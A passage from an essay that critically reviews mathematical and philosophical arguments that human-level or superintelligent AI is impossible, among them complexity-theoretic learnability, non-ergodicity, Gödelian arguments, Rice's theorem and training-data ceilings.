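2. Run the learner many times and test each program it produces on fresh pairs.
3. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

When no program of the permitted size can beat a coin toss, the learner cannot produce one, so the answer is right. When a perfect program exists, each run has some chance of producing a program that beats a coin toss, so repeating the runs makes success nearly certain. For example, a learner that succeeds in one run out of a hundred has less than a 1 per cent chance of failing 500 times in a row. A fast learner would therefore contradict Hirahara's result.

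Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which seems human in casual tests but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They also think that modelling language, perception and planning separately would not help, because a fast way to build and join the parts would also be a fast way to learn the whole.

### Arbitrary data and human data

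The reduction works only if the learner performs well on whatever pairs it receives. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of the problem, but any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently in the proof. A learner could do well on human data and fail on the pairs in Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case the reduction would not work.

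The proof doesn't rely on anything specific to people. Guerzhoy observes that if human behaviour were replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the same argument would "prove" that learning to classify them is intractable, although neural networks have done it since 2012. It would even "prove" this for telling bright pictures from dark ones by their average intensity. Showing that a problem belongs to a family with hard members doesn't show that the problem itself is hard. Guerzhoy compares the case to satisfiability, which is hard in general but easy when every condition has only two parts.

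Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the real difficulty, since actual engineers have worse data than Dr. Ingenia. But they made the task harder in another way by requiring the learner to succeed on every distribution. Human behaviour has much structure that an arbitrary distribution lacks. Chess players, for example, nearly always make legal moves.

A defender might try to repair the proof by finding a human behaviour that cannot be learned from examples, such as encrypting messages. A learner that saw only the encrypted text could not predict it if the key was secret and truly random. Guerzhoy replies that this is not an interesting failure, and indeed no human could predict the text either. He adds that people usually need pen and paper to carry out long algorithms, and that learning may become much easier if the data include what they write down. He does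 not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, but proving that it isn't would require a precise mathematical definition of "human-like", which nobody has.

The performance of language models also makes it hard to believe van Rooij and colleagues' claim that current systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard. Guessing the next fragment of a text at random from 50,000 candidates would succeed about once in 50,000 tries, and even early language models did far better. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns growth as situations get longer, but it suggests that human text is unlike the data that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard.

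Even a valid proof about human behaviour would not rule out superintelligence, because a system could depart from human behaviour by being better. Success in AI-by-Learning means doing what people might do. A chess program that plays a winning move no grandmaster would consider fails by this standard in the very positions where it is strongest. The standard makes sense for *Reclaiming AI*, which is about explaining and reproducing human cognition. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives several general reasons not to read much into how fast a problem's difficulty grows, including that growth rates ignore constant factors and that a small advantage in intelligence can bring disproportionate returns.

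### No free lunch

David Wolpert proved in the 1990s that, averaged over all possible functions, every learner does equally well on inputs it has not seen. This result, called the no-free-lunch theorem, is the simplest example of the gap between arbitrary data and the data people care about.

There are 2⁸ = 256 functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of the eight strings of three bits. A learner sees the correct outputs for six strings and has to predict the other two. Four functions fit what it has seen, one for each way of filling in the last two outputs (00, 01, 10 and 11). Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both outputs right for one of these functions, one right for two of them, and neither right for the fourth. On average it gets one out of two right, the same as a coin toss. Even if all six known outputs equal the first bit of their strings, a learner that expects the pattern to continue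 does no better, on this average, than one that expects it to break.

But the average counts every function equally, and almost all functions have no pattern. There are 2^1,048,576 functions on strings of 20 bits, and programs shorter than 1,000 bits can compute fewer than 2^1,000 of them. A learner that favours simple patterns does better on functions that follow them at the expense of functions that break them, which may hardly ever come up. Researchers call such a preference an inductive bias. Guerzhoy gives the example of convolutional networks, whose wiring suits them to natural images. The theorem shows that a learner needs some bias, but leaves open whether a suitable one exists for general intelligence.

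The Ingenia Theorem is considerably stronger, and pointing out that the world has patterns does not answer it. In Perfect-vs-Chance, the learner may assume that if y is predictable at all, a short and fast program predicts it. Cryptography shows why this assumption may not help. A short program with a secret 128-bit key can turn each x into a bit that, if standard assumptions hold, looks random to anyone without the key. A learner could know the whole program except for the key and still do no better than guessing in any feasible amount of time. So even if a compact mechanism produces human behaviour, the data must also contain clues that let a learner improve gradually.

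Much of human behaviour seems to meet this condition. Children learn language, arithmetic and manners largely from the examples and corrections of people around them, who learned the same way. They could not do this if the behaviour were as hard to learn from examples as a cipher. But children also start with biases that evolution supplied, so their success shows only that human behaviour is learnable with the right bias. It does not show whether current networks have a good enough bias.

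In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) goes further and appeals to the origin of the human species. He argues that if a physical process on Earth produced humans, and if producing beings with human-level language is computationally intractable when P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. A third possibility is that the problem could be hard in general while the instance that evolution solved was easy. Guerzhoy drew the same distinction in his reply to the Ingenia Theorem. But defenders of the theorem can't appeal to this possibility without conceding that general hardness leaves open whether the human case is hard.

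The same paper sorts sceptical arguments about language models by the kind of limit they invoke, such as uncomputability, intractability or too little expressive power. A surprising number are about learnability. One example is the complaint that language models lack a model of the world. A large enough network could represent such a model, so the dispute is about whether training on text produces one.

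### A gamble that ruins most players

Landgrebe and Smith also deny that anyone could obtain the right model, but they start from physics. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025) and their October 2026 essay, they distinguish logic systems, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture, from complex systems. A complex system is out of equilibrium and evolves, its parts depend on one another and on context, and it has no stable set of possible states. They count all organisms and all of inanimate nature as complex.

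The formal core of their argument is ergodicity. In an ergodic system, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. If T moves the system forward by one step and f is a quantity with a finite average, then for almost every starting state x,

lim (1/n) Σ f(Tᵏx) = E[f],

where the sum runs over n successive steps, the limit is for n growing without bound, and E[f] is the average over all states. Throwing dice works this way. If one person throws a die 6,000 times, the average is about 3.5, and the same is true if 6,000 people throw once each. A system is non-ergodic if, for example, it can get stuck in one part of its range, so that what an observer sees depends on where it started.

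Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a very large crowd grows by 5 per cent per round. But a player who wins once and loses once ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times their starting wealth, a loss of about 5 per cent per round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949). If everyone starts with $1,000 and plays 100 rounds, expected wealth is about $131,500, but the typical player has about $5. A few enormous winners account for the average, while roughly 86 per cent of players have lost money.

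A machine learning model's low error on past examples is a reliable guide to its future error only if future cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that non-ergodic processes break this condition. They conclude that, because people and their surroundings are complex and non-ergodic, no sample of human behaviour can be adequate, and a model trained on one will fail when conditions change.

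The gamble does not support that last step. A player's wealth is non-ergodic, but the rule behind it never changes. Anyone who recorded a few hundred rounds would find the two factors and their roughly equal odds. They, or a program of a few lines, could then play well by staking only a quarter of their wealth in each round, which changes the factors to 1.125 and 0.9. A win and a loss together then multiply wealth by 1.0125, so the typical player gains about 0.6 per cent per round and has about $1,860 after 100 rounds.

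Landgrebe and Smith admit that the example does not generalise, because real complex systems lack such regularity. Their argument therefore depends mainly on the absence of recurrent patterns, and little on non-ergodicity. How much of the world has patterns a learner could use is an empirical question. They accept that language models have captured mostly correct syntax, so human behaviour evidently contains some of these patterns.

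### Simulating a brain and matching one

A common objection to Landgrebe and Smith appeals to the universal approximation theorem. They correctly answer that the theorem does not show that training will find the right weights, and that real environments do not stay within a bounded range of inputs. They also say that the theorem presupposes a stable function, which a complex system may not have. This last reply is less convincing, because the input to a function can include a person's history. The function from histories to reactions can then stay the same even when a bad experience changes how the person reacts.

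Another objection comes from physics. The Church-Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can compute anything a person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 Deutsch proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system, a physical version of the thesis now known as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. The computer has to be a quantum one, because a classical Turing machine can't simulate quantum systems perfectly in the strict sense he intended. If the principle is true and the brain is a finite physical system, a computer could simulate a brain and would behave just as intelligently.

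Landgrebe and Smith object that the principle is unproved, and they also point out that a simulation needs equations and a starting state. Simulating a brain would mean specifying the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as the surroundings that constantly affect them. They claim only that nobody can obtain this knowledge, not that the brain's dynamics would be uncomputable if someone had it. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the principle that human-level AI is within reach, because the principle shows at most that such AI is consistent with the laws of physics.

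They also reply, less convincingly, that even an exact simulation of one brain would only reproduce a single path through a non-ergodic process and could not predict an open environment. But a living person also follows a single path and cannot predict an open environment. If the person's behaviour counts as intelligent, so does the behaviour of a simulation that would react to events in the same way.

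The argument therefore depends almost entirely on whether a system has to model a brain to match one. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a review of the book's first edition, shows that the book states as a premise that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software. He distinguishes emulation, which reproduces how a system works, from simulation, which may reproduce only what it does. Two programs, for example, can sort the same list correctly by different methods. An AGI has to fall somewhere within the range of human ability, and Rapaport sees no reason why it would need to copy any particular brain to get there. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." The premise is even harder to defend for superintelligence, because a system meant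 to exceed people has less reason to work as they do.

Rapaport also finds that the book's "cannot" has two meanings. It may mean that no known mathematics can model complex systems, or that no possible mathematics could. Most of the book's evidence supports the first claim, but its conclusion depends on the second. To support the second, the book cites the opinion of leading physicists, including Feynman and Heisenberg, that the necessary revolution in mathematics is impossible. That is an appeal to authority, and Rapaport notes that mathematicians have proved other things impossible. A textbook on complex systems that the book relies on even describes such systems as algorithmic.

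He could have relied more on an example he mentions in passing. The book's own list of complex systems includes steam engines and computers, and engineers built both without a complete mathematical model of either. Similarly, developers of neural networks don't need to understand the model that training produces.

### How people cope with the same world

People cope with the non-ergodic world that is supposed to defeat machines, and Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to do so unprepared. Rapaport explains this ability less mysteriously, arguing that people also rely on partial models and often get things wrong. Following the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, he argues that every model has to leave out most of the world, since anyone who attended to all of it would be too overwhelmed to act. A driver, for example, ignores nearly everything about other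 cars except their positions and movements, and keeps looking and correcting rather than predicting the whole journey in advance.

The book sets a higher standard for machines, saying that a self-driving car needs the sort of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Rapaport replies that human drivers don't have it either, and that what matters is whether such cars cause fewer serious accidents overall, even if some are of new kinds. People also probably don't respond adequately to everything unprecedented. Financial crises, for example, regularly surprise people who have spent their careers studying markets.

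The best part of the case may be that human brains keep changing throughout life, while a deployed language model usually keeps the weights it got from training and adapts only through what it reads and the notes it writes for later use. If the world changed enough, notes might not make up for outdated weights. But developers can retrain a model on new data, and the definition of a learned system doesn't require learning to stop at release. Proponents would need to show that no retraining schedule could keep up with changes that people can adapt to.

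### Contaminated benchmarks and unfamiliar games

Landgrebe and Smith attribute much of the continuing rise in learned systems' test scores to contamination, meaning that test questions or answers have ended up in the training data, rather than to an ability to handle new situations. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from open-source projects. The best models scored close to 80 per cent on it, but in February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results after its evaluators found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions without searching for them. On SWE-bench Pro, which includes code that was not publicly available, leading models scored about 23 per cent when it came out, while comparable models scored over 70 per cent on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that scores dropped partly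 because the newer tasks are longer and harder.

OpenAI's audit also found that the benchmark, though unreliable, sometimes understated models' ability. The evaluators examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some of the tests rejected correct solutions.

It is often impossible to tell whether a benchmark score is contaminated, meaning that the model had already seen the questions. In one study, researchers hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could guess the missing option, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the questions. A review of 55 studies concluded that no method of detecting contamination works consistently. Even without leaks, a benchmark becomes a worse measure once developers make it a target, as Goodhart's law predicts.

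Landgrebe and Smith therefore predict that machines will fail tests whose data are non-ergodic, unavailable during training, continually renewed and resistant to optimisation, because machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". They think a 2025 study of reasoning models by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues already makes this obvious. But they also say they are confident that nobody can design a test of reliability under changing conditions that does not itself become a target for optimisation. If so, no test could meet their requirements, and they could attribute any success to optimisation. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, makes claims that are easier to test. Bakshi argues that 23 separate constraints prevent any single advance in architecture from producing AGI, and offers five predictions, each with a named family of benchmarks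 and a result that would count against the theory.

The best-known recent test of models on unfamiliar problems is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. It places an AI agent in small game-like environments without instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The foundation reported at launch that people could solve every environment, while frontier models scored under 1 per cent. In November, about a month after Landgrebe and Smith's essay, ARC Prize verified a score of 100 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported 79 per cent on the standard set-up for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

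These results are strong evidence against the claim about sequences absent from the training text. An agent exploring an unfamiliar game produces a history of moves and outcomes that no training text contained, and it must use that history to choose its next move. The rise from under 1 per cent took eight months, so the March scores would have been a very bad basis for claiming that there are things learned systems can never do.

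They do not refute the wider thesis. ARC-AGI-3 is a fixed collection of environments, and developers had eight months to prepare their models for games of that type. The difference between 100 and 70.3 per cent shows how much the score still depended on the set-up. Landgrebe and Smith could also reply that a game with fixed rules is a logic system, so success there has no bearing on complex systems.

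That reply would narrow their argument considerably. Mathematics and much of programming also consist of fixed rules, so machines could surpass everyone in those fields even if the argument were right. The argument would still rule out superintelligence in the ordinary sense if it held for business, politics and conversation, where the people involved keep changing. Forecasting would be a fairer test of that claim, since nobody can leak the answer to a question about next year's events. Machines would have to be compared with human forecasters on the same questions, because the humans face the same non-ergodic world and also get many of the answers wrong.

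## Arguments from Gödel and undecidability

Landgrebe and Smith base their case on the claim that mathematics cannot adequately model minds. An older line of argument starts from theorems about the limits of proof and computation, which logicians proved in the 1930s and nobody seriously disputes. It is hard to derive from those theorems a limit that applies to machines but not to people.

### What Gödel proved

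A formal system consists of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system cannot prove every true statement about numbers if it is capable of basic arithmetic and a computer program could list its axioms.

Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, so that facts about proofs became facts about arithmetic. For a given system F, he could then construct a sentence G that is true exactly when F has no proof of G. If F proved G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, because checking a proof is mechanical. That contradicts G, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is true.

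F can reproduce this reasoning, so it can prove "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which a consistent F can't do. A consistent F therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Lucas and Penrose

The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the theorem to argue that minds are not machines. His argument runs:

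1. Every machine is a physical instance of a formal system, since fixed rules determine what it can produce as true.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a Gödel sentence G that it can't produce as true.
3. A human can see that G is true.
4. So the machine is not an adequate model of the human mind.
5. The same reasoning works against every machine, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

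Step 3 is the weak step. Gödel's proof lets a human see that G is true if the machine is consistent, but the machine can prove that conditional too. To assert G outright, the human has to know that the machine is consistent. Knowing this may be easy for a short list of familiar axioms, but for a machine that matched a human mind, it would amount to knowing that one's own reasoning never leads to a contradiction. People have been wrong about the consistency of much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege was confident in his axioms for arithmetic until Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in a 1902 letter.

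Lucas anticipated the objection that humans are inconsistent. He compared human inconsistencies to occasional malfunctions, because people withdraw a claim when they notice a contradiction, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove any statement. But a program can also withdraw a claim when it detects a contradiction.

The physicist Roger Penrose defended a similar argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), and in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he gave a version that doesn't require anyone to inspect a machine. The later version starts by supposing "I am F", which Bui explains is shorthand for the claim that F contains every method of mathematical proof available to humans.

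1. Suppose that I am F.
2. I know that my methods of proof are sound, meaning that they prove only truths. So F is sound, and it stays sound if I add "I am F" as an axiom. Call the larger system F′.
3. Since F′ is sound, its Gödel sentence G′ is true, and F′ can't prove it.
4. But I have just worked out that G′ is true, using only my own methods and the supposition that I am F. F′ contains both, so F′ can prove G′.
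5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

Chalmers replied in 1995 that the problem is in step 2, because assuming that people know their own reasoning is sound leads to a contradiction by itself. An example is the sentence "Penrose can never establish this sentence". If Penrose established it, it would be false, and his methods would be unsound. So if he knows that his methods are sound, he can conclude that he can never establish the sentence, which establishes it. This contradiction arises without assuming that Penrose is a machine, so it can't show that he isn't one.

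The philosopher Panu Raatikainen lists Gödel, Turing, Hilary Putnam, George Boolos and Solomon Feferman among those who found Gödelian arguments against mechanism flawed. Stanisław Krajewski's *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* argues that Gödel's theorems alone don't imply that the mind is more than a machine. According to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), Krajewski thinks they do imply that people can't prove their own consistency. Even Bui, who argues that current neural networks can't reach AGI, rejects the Gödelian argument.

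A machine can also imitate the human's step beyond F. Turing studied adding a system's consistency to it as a new axiom, then repeating the step with the stronger system. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) explains that, with the right choices along the way, every true statement of a certain basic kind becomes provable at some stage. Adding an axiom is mechanical, but no machine can always tell which ways of continuing are valid. This limit would count against machines only if people could always tell, and nobody has shown that they can.

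*Provability of Consistency* (2026) goes further and argues that ordinary arithmetic can verify its own consistency in a different sense, by checking its actual derivations instead of proving Gödel's consistency statement. The case against Lucas doesn't depend on this result. A system's proof of its own consistency is also weak evidence that it is consistent, since an inconsistent system can prove anything.

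Even if the argument worked, it would refute only what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* calls "strong artificial intelligence", the view that a machine could in principle have the same cognitive abilities as humans. Each machine might be unable only to assert its own Gödel sentence, and could still surpass people at everything else. Penrose concluded more broadly that human understanding in general depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate. He would need separate evidence for that, because the theorem supplies only the Gödel sentences.

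### Defining general intelligence out of existence

Many recent proofs that AGI is impossible define general intelligence as the ability to solve every problem, present a problem that no algorithm can solve, and conclude that no machine can be generally intelligent. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) find that most deductive results of this kind combine the liar's paradox with diagonalization, a method that goes back to Georg Cantor.

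The standard example of an unsolvable problem is the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program P and uses H to check whether P stops when given its own text. D runs forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, it therefore stops exactly when H outputs that it doesn't. H is wrong in this case, so no such H can exist.

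If general intelligence requires solving this problem, no machine or human has it. A person who read one line of code per second for 80 years, without sleeping, would get through about 2.5 billion lines, so no one could finish reading a program with three billion. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, concludes that "universal problem solving" is either impossible or empty as a definition. If the definition includes only problems that a machine can solve, whether a system counts as general depends entirely on which problems are chosen. Majumdar adds that humans are not general in any formal sense, since they are adapted to a narrow range of tasks and routinely fail at large-scale arithmetic.

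The change of definition isn't always obvious. A proof may define AGI as human-level performance on all cognitive tasks, and then show that no algorithm meets a standard humans don't meet either, which is to give a nearly optimal answer to every problem in some infinite set. Another variant is that a system with a finite set of symbols can't form concepts outside that set, so an AI with only Newtonian vocabulary could never conceive of time as relative. But combinations of old symbols can express new concepts, as when Einstein introduced relative time in 1905 with the same alphabet and much the same mathematical notation that Newtonian physicists used.

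*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) argues that language models are subject to incompleteness, and that adding a verifier moves the limit without removing it. It concedes that the same holds for human mathematical reasoning, if one models that reasoning as a finite formal system. The limit would then apply to both, so it cannot show that machines must remain less capable than people.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

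Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove something much more careful. They consider AI systems that can either answer a question or abstain by saying "don't know", and they define three properties:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer.
- A group of people trusts a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate, whether because of a proof, tests or both.
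- A system is a human-level reasoner if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to an instance of the task, the system has some chance of solving that instance.

No system can have all three. The main proof concerns program verification, where the task is to determine whether a given program stops on every input. For any AI system A, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that they call Gödel_program. Its input is another program P and a step-by-step record T of a run of A. In outline, it works like this:

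1. Check that T is a valid record of A examining P. If not, stop.
2. If T ends with any verdict other than "P always stops", stop.
3. Otherwise, run P on the input (P, T) and return an answer different from P's.

Only step 3 could run forever, but Gödel_program reaches it only after A has declared that P always stops. If A is accurate, P does always stop. Anyone who trusts A can therefore prove that Gödel_program always stops.

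A itself can't give this answer. If it did, there would be a record T of that run, and someone could give Gödel_program its own text and T as input. Gödel_program would then run itself on that same input and return an answer different from its own, which is impossible. So A must abstain on a question that the people who trust it can easily answer.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning and for determining whether a path connects two points in a graph. Their version for finite problems uses a program that calls A to determine whether the program itself will stop within T steps, and that stops only if A answers that it won't. If A has slightly fewer than T steps to work with, it must abstain, although people who trust A have a short proof that the program won't stop in time. Another theorem requires probabilities within 25 percentage points of the truth for every program,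 instead of perfect accuracy. Such a system, if it always finishes, still abstains on some program that stops with at least 99 per cent probability.

These proofs avoid the gap in Lucas's argument because they state the machine's accuracy as an assumption. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim to separate humans from every AI. They also acknowledge that their results concern worst cases, so a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Developers could train a new version of A to handle the old Gödel_program, but the new version would have its own Gödel_program.

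The humans' advantage comes from their position, not from being human, since a second AI that trusted A could give the same short proof. A could even prove that its Gödel_program always stops if A is accurate. The people who trust A add only the assumption that A is accurate. A system that makes one mistake in a billion answers isn't accurate in the required sense, so the theorem doesn't prevent it from reasoning as well as a human, or far better. Human mathematicians make mistakes more often than that. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out superintelligence, though it is a serious obstacle to building one that is guaranteed never to be wrong.

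### Can a test recognise superintelligence?

Undecidability also limits how well anyone can tell which programs are superintelligent. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Behaviour here means which outputs a program gives for which inputs. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, apply the theorem to superintelligence and conclude that people may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived.

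*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof of Rice's theorem. Suppose S is a superintelligent program and someone has a perfect algorithmic test for superintelligence. To find out whether a program M stops on an input w, they could write a new program that runs M on w and, if M stops, then behaves like S. If M never stops, the new program never answers, so it isn't superintelligent. Testing the new program would therefore reveal whether M stops. No algorithm can do that in every case, so no such test exists.

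Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that intelligence also depends on speed. A ChatGPT that took a year to answer each question would seem much less intelligent, and a superintelligence would have to beat people at bullet chess, where each player has a minute or two for the whole game. Every fast program has slower equivalents that give the same outputs. So if speed counts, superintelligence depends on more than a program's outputs, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply. Fox concludes that superintelligence "may well be decidable".

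Fox is right about Rice's theorem, but a speed requirement doesn't by itself make the question decidable. A program could answer as S would, except that on an input n symbols long it first runs M for n steps and prints nonsense if M has stopped by then. This extra work takes little time. If M never stops, the program is as good as S on inputs of every length. If M stops after a million steps, the program fails on every input of a million symbols or more. A perfect test for good answers at every length would therefore again solve the halting problem.

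The question becomes decidable in principle if the program has a time limit and only inputs up to a fixed length count, because someone could run it on all of them and check the answers against a fixed standard. Nobody could do this in practice, since there are about 10³⁰¹ inputs of 1,000 bits. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) similarly describes the undecidability as asymptotic, since it concerns programs with no bound on time or memory. Real machines have both bounds, so the obstacle for them is the amount of computation that checking requires.

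The same point weakens Majumdar's theorem that no algorithm can certify for every agent whether it is an AGI. Majumdar's definition of AGI includes a budget of time and memory, yet the proof applies Rice's theorem as if the budget made no difference. Majumdar also concludes that recursive self-improvement is ill-posed if it relies on an agent certifying its successors. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) constructs a successor that runs the test on itself and is good if the test rejects it but bad if the test accepts it, so the test can't be right about it. But Good's intelligence explosion doesn't require a perfect test. Designers could try out successors, keep those that seem better and tolerate some errors.

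### Powerful predictors have to be complex

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proves a theorem that limits what anyone can prove about very general learners. The paper considers programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. Such a program learns a sequence if, after some point, all its predictions are right.

For every predictor, one can generate a sequence of 0s and 1s that it gets wrong at every step, by always writing the opposite of its prediction. If a predictor first guesses 0 and then repeats the last digit it saw, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, a pattern that a child would spot.

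A program can generate a sequence that defeats a given predictor by flipping each of its predictions, so it need be barely longer than the predictor. Legg defines the complexity of a sequence or predictor as the length of the shortest program that produces it. Up to a fixed constant, a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity n must have a complexity of at least n. Legg also proves that such predictors exist with complexity only slightly greater than n. The theorem rules out a short program that can learn to predict everything, but it sets no upper limit on what increasingly large systems can learn to predict.

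Beyond some level of complexity, however, we can't use proofs to identify these predictors. Suppose a formal system proves only truths about predictors. A short program could search its proofs for one showing that some predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n, and then output that predictor. The program would need a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes only about 20 bits to write when n is a million. It would thus be a short description of a predictor whose shortest description has about a million bits, which is a contradiction, so the system contains no such proof. Legg estimates that, for reasonable formal systems, such proofs stop existing when n is on the order of 1,000.

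Legg shows that one simple predictor can learn every sequence for which some program computes the nth digit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, though the predictor itself would be hopelessly slow. Only sequences that are practically impossible to compute require complex predictors, and a superintelligence could do without predicting those. The unprovability also depends on the formal system, since stronger axioms can make a particular proof possible, though someone would need a reason to believe them. Legg infers that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental, much as the development of language models is now.

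### Why proofs about particular systems remain possible

If superintelligence requires good answers on inputs of unlimited length, no general test can determine from a program's code whether it is superintelligent. This hinders attempts to certify that some programs must be superintelligent as much as attempts to certify that others can't be. Legg's theorem also shows that a predictor can have great general power even when this can't be proved in a given formal system.

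But even if no algorithm can answer a question for every program, the answer can still be proved for some programs. As Fox points out, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it solves a problem in NP, yet researchers have identified many particular problems in NP. Similarly, a program that always prints "no" is provably not superintelligent. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that formal verification could ever cover a superintelligence, but they note that engineers use it on restricted kinds of program, for example in train scheduling. A test can also be correct every time it gives a verdict if it is allowed to answer "don't know" for some programs.

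Undecidability doesn't rule out a proof that some class of learned systems can never be superintelligent. Circuit lower bounds are also proofs about restricted classes, and a single pass through a transformer is restricted enough that it always stops. But if an agent has unlimited memory and can write and run any program, no algorithm can predict everything it will do from its weights and prompt. Proving that no such agent could be superintelligent would require a limit that holds whatever program the agent runs. One such limit is that the agent can't solve the halting problem, but as far as anyone knows, humans can't either.

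## Whether training data set a ceiling

The limits that Gödel and Turing discovered apply to people as well as machines. Training data seem to impose a limit on machines alone, because people wrote nearly all the text that language models learn from in pretraining. Sophia, who offers four separate proofs that no current AI architecture can produce superintelligence, calls this limit the Majority Ceiling and writes that "a system that converges on majority opinion cannot exceed it".

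A more careful version of the argument combines three claims. First, pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people would write next, so even a perfectly trained model would only write as people do. Second, more computation wouldn't help, because processing data can't add information to it. Third, the model couldn't write better data for itself, because models trained on their own output get worse. Each claim is based on a real result. But even if the argument succeeded, a system at the ceiling would be as good as the people who wrote its data, and many fast copies of it could still amount to a speed or collective superintelligence.

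### Imitators that outperform their teachers

Suppose three experts each answer 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. The chance that all three are right is 0.7³ = 0.343, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4 per cent of the time. With eleven such experts, it is right about 92 per cent of the time. A model that learned from all eleven and always gave their most common answer would outperform each of them without using any information beyond theirs.

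In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in chess. They trained small transformers to continue the written records of games from the website Lichess. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. They did not give the models the rules or a representation of the board.

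The result depended on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses among likely continuations. Suppose 60 per cent of players find the right move in some position and the rest make various blunders. At a temperature of 1, the model copies these proportions and blunders 40 per cent of the time. At a temperature near zero, it always plays the most common move, which is the right one. Zhang and colleagues proved that, if all teachers contribute equally, an ideal imitator at temperature 1 can't outperform the best of them, because its average result is the average of theirs.

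At sampling temperatures near zero, the chess models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score roughly 95 per cent of the points. Most of the improvement came from a few positions in each game where the most common move avoided a serious mistake.

But the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the players were too alike. Weak players' mistakes cancel out in a majority vote when they differ, but the vote preserves a mistake that everyone makes. If the eleven experts all erred on the same questions, their majority would be right only 70 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues also stress that removing errors is no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond a human expert. A rating of 1500 is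 far below a grandmaster's.

Another of their theorems may matter more for language models. If each teacher is reliable in one area and guesses elsewhere, a model trained to imitate them all and sampled at low temperature outperforms every one of them on a set of questions that spans several areas. No human has read widely in every science, so a model could be better overall than any of its teachers without being better than the specialists in their own fields.

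Predicting a text can also be much harder than writing it, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has pointed out. Someone can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes from the product, a model would have to factor it, which the writer never did. Training therefore rewards some abilities that the writers lack, though it may not succeed in producing them.

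### Information and the work of finding it

The claim that processing adds no information is a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let X be an unknown fact, Y the data, and Z anything a program computes from Y without further access to X. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I measures, in bits, how much one thing reveals about another. If a library contains no trace of where someone hid a coin, no analysis of the library will find the coin.

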